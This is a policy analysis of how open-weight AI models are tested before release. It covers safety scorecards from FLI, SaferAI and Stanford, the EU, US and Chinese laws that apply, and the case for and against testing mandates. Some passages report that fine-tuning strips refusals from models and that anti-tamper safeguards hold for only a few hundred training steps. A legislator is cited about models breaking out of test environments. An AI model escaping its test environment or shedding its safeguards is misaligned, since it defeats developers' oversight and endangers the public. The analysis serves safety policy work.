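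That gap may be modest in biology, as it was for gpt-oss, but gpt-oss is one model from 2025. The Japanese result shows that changing the surrounding software can matter far more, even without any training.

Fine-tuning can strip refusals from closed models too. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI found that this still worked on the latest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune, and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing these safeguards, notes that papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the safeguards, the best held for only several hundred steps.

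That difference is a good reason for outsiders to test whether the extra safety training in Meta's Muse Spark Open survives fine-tuning, but no such test is publicly known.

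## How do independent scorecards rate open-weight developers?

Several nonprofits and universities grade AI developers, while outside testers usually examine one model at a time. The grades are based mostly on what the companies have published about their safety work. Most open-weight developers get low marks, though sometimes only because they have published little.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives companies letter grades twice a year. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' frontier safety frameworks from 0 to 100%. The table combines grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's full account of its scores. (SaferAI updated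 its ratings in July 2026.)

| Developer | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | No framework |
| Alibaba | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No framework |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No framework |
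| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No framework |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |
| NVIDIA | Not graded | Not graded | 16% |

Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, came first on both scorecards, but with only a C+ and 34%.

FLI's letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C after losing 0.03 points, while Google lost 0.07 and kept its C. DeepSeek's score fell more substantially, by more than half. Meta was the only company graded in both editions whose score rose. Meta had failed in FLI's first edition in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

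### How FLI reaches a grade

FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They also send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain they review. FLI averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the company's final score.

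The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. Nobody outside can therefore work out how much a particular test or missing document changed a company's mark. Only the last step is open to a rough check. In July 2026 Meta got a D+ in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, a C- for its safety framework, a D- for current harms and an F for existential safety. On the American scale, where a D+ is worth 1.3 points, that gives:

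(1.3 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0) / 6 = 1.05

Meta's published score is 1.32, probably because FLI averages the exact scores and rounds down only when it assigns letters.

Dangerous-capability testing falls mainly under risk assessment, which is worth a sixth of the total. If Meta had earned an A there (4.0 points), its overall score would have risen by at most 0.45, to about 1.8, a C-. The other domains cover topics such as whistleblower protection, military contracts, and whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These are weak evidence of how well a company tested a model before publishing the weights, though they may be good reasons to trust or distrust the company.

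### How SaferAI got 21% for Meta

SaferAI's method is easier to follow. Its researchers score each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion the company never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and so on up to 100%. At least two other researchers review the scores, and SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 of them.

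Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, which means working out how a risk could lead to harm. This was the highest score among the 12 companies, because Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios and the abilities a model would need for each. Risk modelling is one part of a dimension called risk identification. Another part is having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and no company scored above 10% for this. Meta's weighted average for risk identification was 23%.

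Meta got 27% for risk analysis, 20% for risk treatment (its safeguards) and 15% for governance. The four dimensions count equally:

(23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion, which came to 75% for governance. If Meta rewrote only its governance rules to that standard, its total would rise to about 36%, above Anthropic's, without any extra testing.

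That improvement would be useful, because an independent auditor or a named risk officer can stop a bad release. But SaferAI scores only what a company promises, so its ratings don't show whether the promise is adequate or whether the company keeps it. A developer could earn a high mark for a clearly defined danger threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

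SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this, but it would be better if someone else scored that framework.

### Why Meta beats Google on one scorecard

SaferAI rated Meta one point above Google in December 2025, whereas FLI has consistently rated Google well above Meta. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

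The main reason is that SaferAI assesses only the frameworks. Meta's contained more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down. FLI also counts model cards, safety research and benchmark results, and Google has produced much more of that material. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for judging Meta's commitments, and FLI's for judging the company's wider record.

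This doesn't explain the whole difference. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, where its experts gave Google a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. Those revisions may have changed the order, or the experts may have weighed the same points differently. A one-point gap on SaferAI's scale is too small to show which framework is better.

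### Do open weights raise or lower a grade?

In FLI's index, releasing open weights can both lower and raise a company's score within the current harms domain. One indicator measures whether a company prevents people from fine-tuning away its safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published the weights of their flagship models without tamper-resistant safeguards, which counts against them. The user privacy indicator measures whether customers can run a powerful model on their own computers, which counts in favour of DeepSeek and Z.ai.

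Both points are reasonable, but which matters more should depend on the model. A hospital's ability to keep patient data in-house could easily outweigh the risk of misuse for a weak model, but probably not for one that can build working cyberattacks. FLI leaves that judgement to each expert.

The evidence sheets also contain apparent mistakes about open weights. Under fine-tuning, FLI recorded the weights of Meta's Muse Spark as protected, but under privacy it seems to have recorded them as available for private hosting. Under fine-tuning, it also listed Grok-1 as xAI's open release and left out Grok 2.5, which xAI had published more than nine months before FLI stopped collecting evidence.

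A larger problem is that FLI grades each company's risk assessment on its flagship model, which was closed for both OpenAI (GPT-5.5) and Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Either company's grade is therefore a poor guide to its open models. The flagship assessment that earned OpenAI a C+ doesn't cover its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, and Google's thin reporting on Gemma 4 does little harm to its grade.

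Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the July edition, when its flagship model was the closed Muse Spark. Meta had published a long safety report on that model, so the experts had more to grade. They could not consider Muse Spark Open, whose weights came out in October.

FLI includes some measures of how models behave, but they mostly cover unmodified models. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 refused 94% of the harmful requests in AIR-Bench, a large set of prompts based on regulations and company policies. This was the highest score in the index. A later model, GLM-5.3, refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform.

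### IBM's 95 out of 100

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, produces a very different ranking because it measures how much companies disclose about their models and practices. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team chooses indicators, gathers information about each company, scores the company, and then works with it to clarify its practices and improve its disclosures. Topics range from a model's size and architecture to the energy and water used to build it.

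In the December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95 out of 100, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. IBM's score reflects impressive openness about its Granite models, but the company has published little or nothing about whether Granite could help someone make a weapon. A company can therefore score close to 100 while leaving out the evidence most relevant to an open release.

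Stanford CRFM found that the five open-weight developers in the index outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. IBM's score makes the open-weight average much higher. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known than IBM's, average about 30, compared with 40 for all 13 companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* likewise concluded that openness does not guarantee transparency.

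Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) classifies Mistral and OpenAI as closed developers despite their open releases, because it grades Mistral's closed Medium 3 and OpenAI's closed o3.

Stanford (2025) reported that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, Mistral's from 55 to 18, and the average from 58 to 40. Some of the decline in the average comes from changes in method, because the team changed its indicators for the first time and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. Meta's and Mistral's scores fell much more than the average, so both probably disclosed less about their newer models, but the scores can't show how much less.

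### Who kept the Seoul promise?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published a frontier safety framework, including Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks. METR compares what the policies contain but does not grade them.

Stelling and colleagues named six signatories that had not published a framework by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. All except Inflection are known for open-weight models. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, are not among these six or METR's 12. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, more than two years after they promised one.

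A list like this fairly tests whether companies kept one simple promise. It doesn't distinguish strict frameworks from vague ones, or companies that follow their policies from those that ignore them. It also leaves out developers that never signed. Alibaba, for example, made no promise at Seoul, but that is little reason to think its releases are safer than Mistral's.

These editions of the three company scorecards leave out some important developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax, Thinking Machines and Ai2. FLI chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, SaferAI scores only companies that have a framework, and the Stanford team scored only 13 of the 23 companies it contacted. Moonshot is missing even though its Kimi K3 was among the strongest open models of 2026. Thinking Machines and Ai2 have published useful safety evidence but received no grade for it.

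### Rating models instead of companies

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids the flagship problem by rating models. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it tracks models from 15 developers for risks involving hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that one-off outside tests do not show how risks change over time.

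Rating each model separately suits open weights better than rating the whole company, because a developer's closed flagship and its downloadable model can get different ratings. It also puts less weight on how much a company chooses to publish. But the ratings come too late to stop a release. Concordia also has a commercial tie to DeepSeek, one of the developers it monitors, through its paid assessment of V4 Pro. It would need to keep disclosing such ties for its ratings to remain credible.

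Another tracker of individual models, launched in December 2026, measures how they behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). An agent that misbehaves endangers the people who rely on it, which is a separate risk from a criminal using the same model to make a weapon.

### Have the ratings changed anything?

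Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Z.ai answered FLI's 2026 survey. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had failed to respond. Answering the survey is one of FLI's indicators, so not responding can directly lower a company's grade and also leaves the experts with less evidence.

The Stanford index has the clearest effect on disclosure. Seven companies, including IBM, Meta, Google and OpenAI, submitted transparency reports on their flagship models for the 2025 edition. The Stanford team had to prepare its own reports on DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI.

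There is much weaker evidence that a rating made any developer test a model more carefully. SaferAI raised Meta's score from 14% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta published its framework between the two ratings, but it had already promised to do so at Seoul. SaferAI also changed its method, from reading all of a company's public documents to reading only the company's framework, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

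Ratings have not stopped companies from weakening their rules. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. FLI's experts found in 2026 that Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios also led with this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

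In July 2026 FLI recommended that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework, and in December the company published a summary of its rules for releasing models. FLI's recommendation probably had little influence on the policy, because DeepSeek had ignored FLI's survey and based its red lines on a Chinese framework. If FLI counts the policy in its next scorecard, DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks could rise before the company is known to have applied the rules to any model.

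## Does this record show that mandates are unnecessary?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as it could as a safety test, though no law required this. Opponents of binding rules can fairly cite that example. But most developers did much less, so the record does not show that voluntary testing is enough. It also doesn't show that a mandate would work better, partly because few of these releases were subject to one.

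### Which laws applied to open releases?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-teaming. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 calculations in training, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of that. Even above the threshold, a company only had to report its results, and a bad result would not have blocked a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1's weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a sharp turn from governing AI's risks to winning a race against China.

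The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose that exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. They must then also reduce the risks they find in testing and report serious incidents.

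Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by following the EU's code of practice, though signing it is voluntary, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new one, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. Open weights get no exemption, but few open models may be large enough to qualify. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at each step. By the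 usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, it would cross the threshold only after training on:

10^26 / (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Later training also counts towards the compute total, but Muse Spark Open probably fell below SB 53's threshold. If so, the law did not stop Meta from publishing the weights first and promising the full evaluation report "soon".

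New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. The laws could have influenced releases before 2027 only if developers were preparing for them.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments of many services offered to the Chinese public. The rules mainly cover content, such as banned political material and discrimination. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China as a service, so they apply more directly to a developer's chatbot than to its model weights.

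The table shows how these laws applied to five prominent releases. The compute figures are estimates.

| Model | Weights released | Training calculations | Legal duty to test for severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No; the EU's duties had not begun |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | No; the EU's duties had not begun |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | Probably not; below the EU threshold |
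| Inkling | July 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably, under EU law, but before enforcement |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 2 × 10^25 | Probably, under EU law |

The gpt-oss estimate is based on the assumption that training took 2.1 million chip-hours and that each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. OpenAI released the model three days after the EU's duties began, but the testing duty would apply only if the estimate were too low by a factor of more than three.

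### Did a law cause any of the testing?

OpenAI's study, the most thorough published on an open model, was probably voluntary, as were Meta's 2024 uplift studies. It is less clear whether testing of the 2026 releases was voluntary.

Thinking Machines named a European representative in its summary of Inkling's training data. EU law requires developers from outside the EU to appoint one, but exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The company may therefore have concluded that Inkling was a systemic-risk model, which the law would also have required it to test. It may equally have appointed the representative as a precaution.

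Mistral, a French company, signed the EU's code, so the law's influence might be expected to show in its testing. The code lists four risks for signatories to consider: CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the red-teaming Mistral described for Large 4 focused on hacking, which was also a selling point of the model. That focus fits a commercial motive better than a legal one, although Mistral may have given regulators a fuller assessment in private.

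DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers almost the same four risks as the European code, omitting only radiological and nuclear weapons. European law may have influenced the Chinese company, even though it never signed the code. The overlap could also have come from the Chinese framework on which DeepSeek based its red lines, or from experts everywhere worrying about the same risks.

Legal risk has also changed releases without improving testing, as when Meta excluded Europeans from its Llama 3.2 vision models.

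In the United States, the government influenced companies without a mandate. The first draft of President Trump's June 2026 order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final version asked for up to 30 days of voluntary review and ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing. Mondaq suggested that participation could still become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk reputational damage and closer scrutiny. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that OpenAI delayed a group of new tools while officials finished the framework, and that industry executives thought it risky to skip the review.

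That pressure mostly did not apply to open models, because the framework defines the models it covers as closed-source (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In August, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

### The case against mandates

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for a supportive environment for open models. A year later, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and IBM, signed NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that developers lose control of weights after publication, but warn against "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to demonstrated harms. Mark Zuckerberg went further in his August 2026 manifesto, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that any policy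 that slowed American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk.

Most of these organisations have a commercial interest in open models, but some supporters of openness do not. Fortune (2026) reported that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg out of touch but agreed with him that open-source AI is important. Someone can value open models and still want developers to test them first. Much of the open letter argues against prohibiting open weights, which is a different policy from requiring tests.

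OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Mistral all brought in outsiders to test their models before releasing the weights. Companies have a commercial reason to test, since a disaster involving a company's model would badly damage its business. But the review by Paskov and colleagues showed that these three developers are not typical.

Companies also tested voluntarily while governments were considering rules. The White House secured the first promises in 2023, and some companies may have tested partly to show that legislation was unnecessary. If so, a government that permanently ruled out mandates would remove one reason for testing, though it is unclear how much that reason mattered.

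*No catastrophe has happened.* No publicly known catastrophe has been traced to an open-weight model. This is real evidence against the most alarming predictions of 2023, but it says little about today's models, because most of the clean record comes from weaker ones. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on a browser's engine, in late August 2026. By early December it had been available for about 14 weeks, or 0.27 years. Suppose models like it would cause one catastrophe every two years on average. The chance of seeing none in that time would be:

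e^(−0.27/2) ≈ 87%

Someone who initially considered this rate and complete safety equally likely should now be about 53% confident in complete safety. Even a very dangerous model would probably have a clean record so far.

Harm may also go unnoticed or unattributed. An attacker who runs a model at home leaves no record with the model's developer, and the open letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace.

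In a related argument about biology, Zuckerberg pointed out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he proposed changing strategy if harmful examples emerge. That would work for a hosted model, but with an open one the change could apply only to the next release. His proposal to control the physical materials is more promising, since it would protect against misuse of models already released.

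*National rules won't reach foreign developers.* This is the best of the arguments. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A source familiar with the American review told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's good graces and that "China doesn't care about that". If American rules delayed American models or made them scarce, users could switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards, which would make things worse.

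But a government has some influence over foreign models. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a model there, though it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European business. NTIA noted in 2024 that the American government could require model-sharing platforms to block restricted weights. That would make a model harder to find, but would not stop a developer from using a Chinese site. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can also help, but only at the right chokepoints.

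It is easier to check how much waiting hurts a developer. Zuckerberg valued even a two-month lead highly, yet Meta took longer than that to publish Muse Spark Open after promising it. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice, and both models still found users. A month of testing would probably hurt a developer more if it were releasing its best model in a close race.

Zuckerberg also proposed that, instead of a fixed review period, companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training and provide engineers to help patch critical systems. This could give defenders more time than a 30-day window would. But an unfinished model may be less capable than the one the company releases, and the plan gives the government no power to delay publication if it finds a serious problem.

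Tests go out of date, so a law that named particular benchmarks in 2024 would be nearly useless now. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a deeper problem in its response to a proposed federal framework, arguing that the framework's central requirements, severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The record supports much of this criticism. For example, if a law had set a pass mark of 3 out of 16 on the test that Japan's government ran on GLM-5.3, whether the model passed would have depended on three software settings.

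Testing tools are unreliable, whether the testing is voluntary or required. That is a good argument against writing a benchmark and a pass mark into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to look for dangerous capabilities with the best methods available and to explain what they did.

### The case for mandates

Three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more, with civil penalties for violations. "No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, a Democrat (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wanted companies to show they had "done their homework" before wide use and outsiders to check the work. But Jacobs's main example was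 companies' own models breaking out of test environments, which is a different problem from criminals modifying a published model.

OpenAI also wants a mandate. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company requested testing protocols, independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before deployment. So the company behind the best example of voluntary testing doesn't think voluntary testing is enough. OpenAI could also benefit commercially, because it sells closed models and strict rules could hold back cheaper open competitors.

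Careful releases are rare. Google reported less about Gemma's dangerous capabilities as the models got stronger, and several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul two years earlier. A law with penalties would at least give companies a stronger reason to keep such promises.

That does not show that companies would test well under a mandate. Chinese law required developers to control what their chatbots said but did not clearly require tests for weapons knowledge, and the developers published very little about such tests in 2025. Companies may respond to a badly written mandate in the same way, doing only what it specifies and skipping the more important test. A compulsory audit could likewise examine only a company's procedures, as IBM's voluntary audit did.

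Under voluntary testing, a developer that gets a worrying score can keep it private, describe the model as "in line with" others, and release the weights. Outsiders then see mostly good results and cannot tell how many bad ones are missing. A law could fix this weakness more easily than it could fix the tests themselves.

One argument for mandates is that a developer that waits a month for tests loses customers to a rival that does not, while a rule requiring both to wait would put neither at a disadvantage. The record moderately supports this argument. Most safety delays were short, but Z.ai and Mistral held back weights despite strong competition, so competition does not make waiting impossible. A mandate would also remove the disadvantage only among the companies it covered.

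*One careless release can undo everyone else's care.* To take invented numbers, suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance a year of publishing a dangerously capable model without adequate tests. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Now suppose a mandate covers five of them and cuts their risk to 1% each:

1 − (0.99^5 × 0.95^5) ≈ 26%

The mandate helps, but most of the danger remains because it comes from the five developers the law doesn't cover. Supporters of mandates are right that good behaviour by the best companies isn't enough, but a national law isn't enough either, for the same reason. How much the law helps also depends on whether the strongest models come from the developers it covers.

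### Positions between the two

#### Duties above a threshold

A law could exempt most models and require thorough testing only of the dangerous ones. This would spare a nonprofit like Ai2 weeks of expert testing on a model far less capable than the best ones.

Training compute is the easiest threshold to check, and both the EU and California use it. But gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek R1 were among the best open models of their time, and both probably fell below the EU's threshold. Some biological design tools are far smaller, with only hundreds of millions of parameters according to NTIA, and a size threshold written for chatbots would miss them.

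A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. A two-step rule would solve this. Every developer above a fairly small size, and every maker of specialised biology models, would run inexpensive automated tests with the model's refusals removed. Only models that scored near a danger level would need worst-case fine-tuning and outside testers. Regulators could update the tests without a new law. They would still have to check that developers had made a serious effort in the first step, since a careless effort would let a dangerous model skip the second.

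#### A duty to disclose, but not to pass

A disclosure rule would let a developer publish any model but require it to say what it tested and what it found. SB 53 is close to this for the largest models. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would require companies to disclose information about how they build, train and deploy models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026)).

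DeepSeek expanded its safety reporting on R1 when reviewers at *Nature* requested it, which is some evidence that asking developers for more safety information works. A disclosure rule could require such reporting from every developer before it releases a model's weights, and regulators wouldn't need to know what safety threshold models should meet.

Under a disclosure rule, developers might test less in order to have less to disclose. The rule would therefore need to cover testing effort as well as results: whether the tests included removing the model's refusals and training it for harmful tasks, how much the developer spent, and which version it tested. Developers would have to be allowed to answer "We did not test this", but the answer would have to be public. Some biological details should go only to the government, because they could help attackers.

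Disclosure alone would not have stopped a company determined to release a dangerous model, but requiring developers to disclose some weeks before releasing the weights would have let outsiders see that decision while they could still object.

#### Power to block the worst releases

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarized the terms from Politico's reporting. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would examine companies and their models, and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours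 of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

"Imminent" is a poor test for open weights because an attacker might need six months to retrain a downloaded model and prepare an attack. The harm could be foreseeable on release day without being imminent, and by the time it became imminent, it would be too late to block the release. The SAFE AI Act outline has a similar problem, since Jacobs described its emergency power as covering "serious and immediate danger". The test for open weights should be whether a release would make severe harm substantially more likely at any later time.

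Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He preferred the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering combining a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

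A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It stays relevant longer than a list of benchmarks, because what counts as reasonable can change as testing improves. A court could ask why a developer that knew about worst-case fine-tuning didn't try it. But if a lawsuit comes only after the harm, someone first has to trace the harm to the model.

#### Protection in return for testing

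The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor generally protects a company from some legal liability if it meets stated conditions. A government could require adequate testing as a condition, so that a developer that ran worst-case fine-tuning and published the results would face less risk of a lawsuit if someone later misused its model. This would reward careful developers without forbidding anyone to publish. However, it would attract only companies that feared American courts, and if the required tests were too easy, a careless developer could gain protection with little effort.
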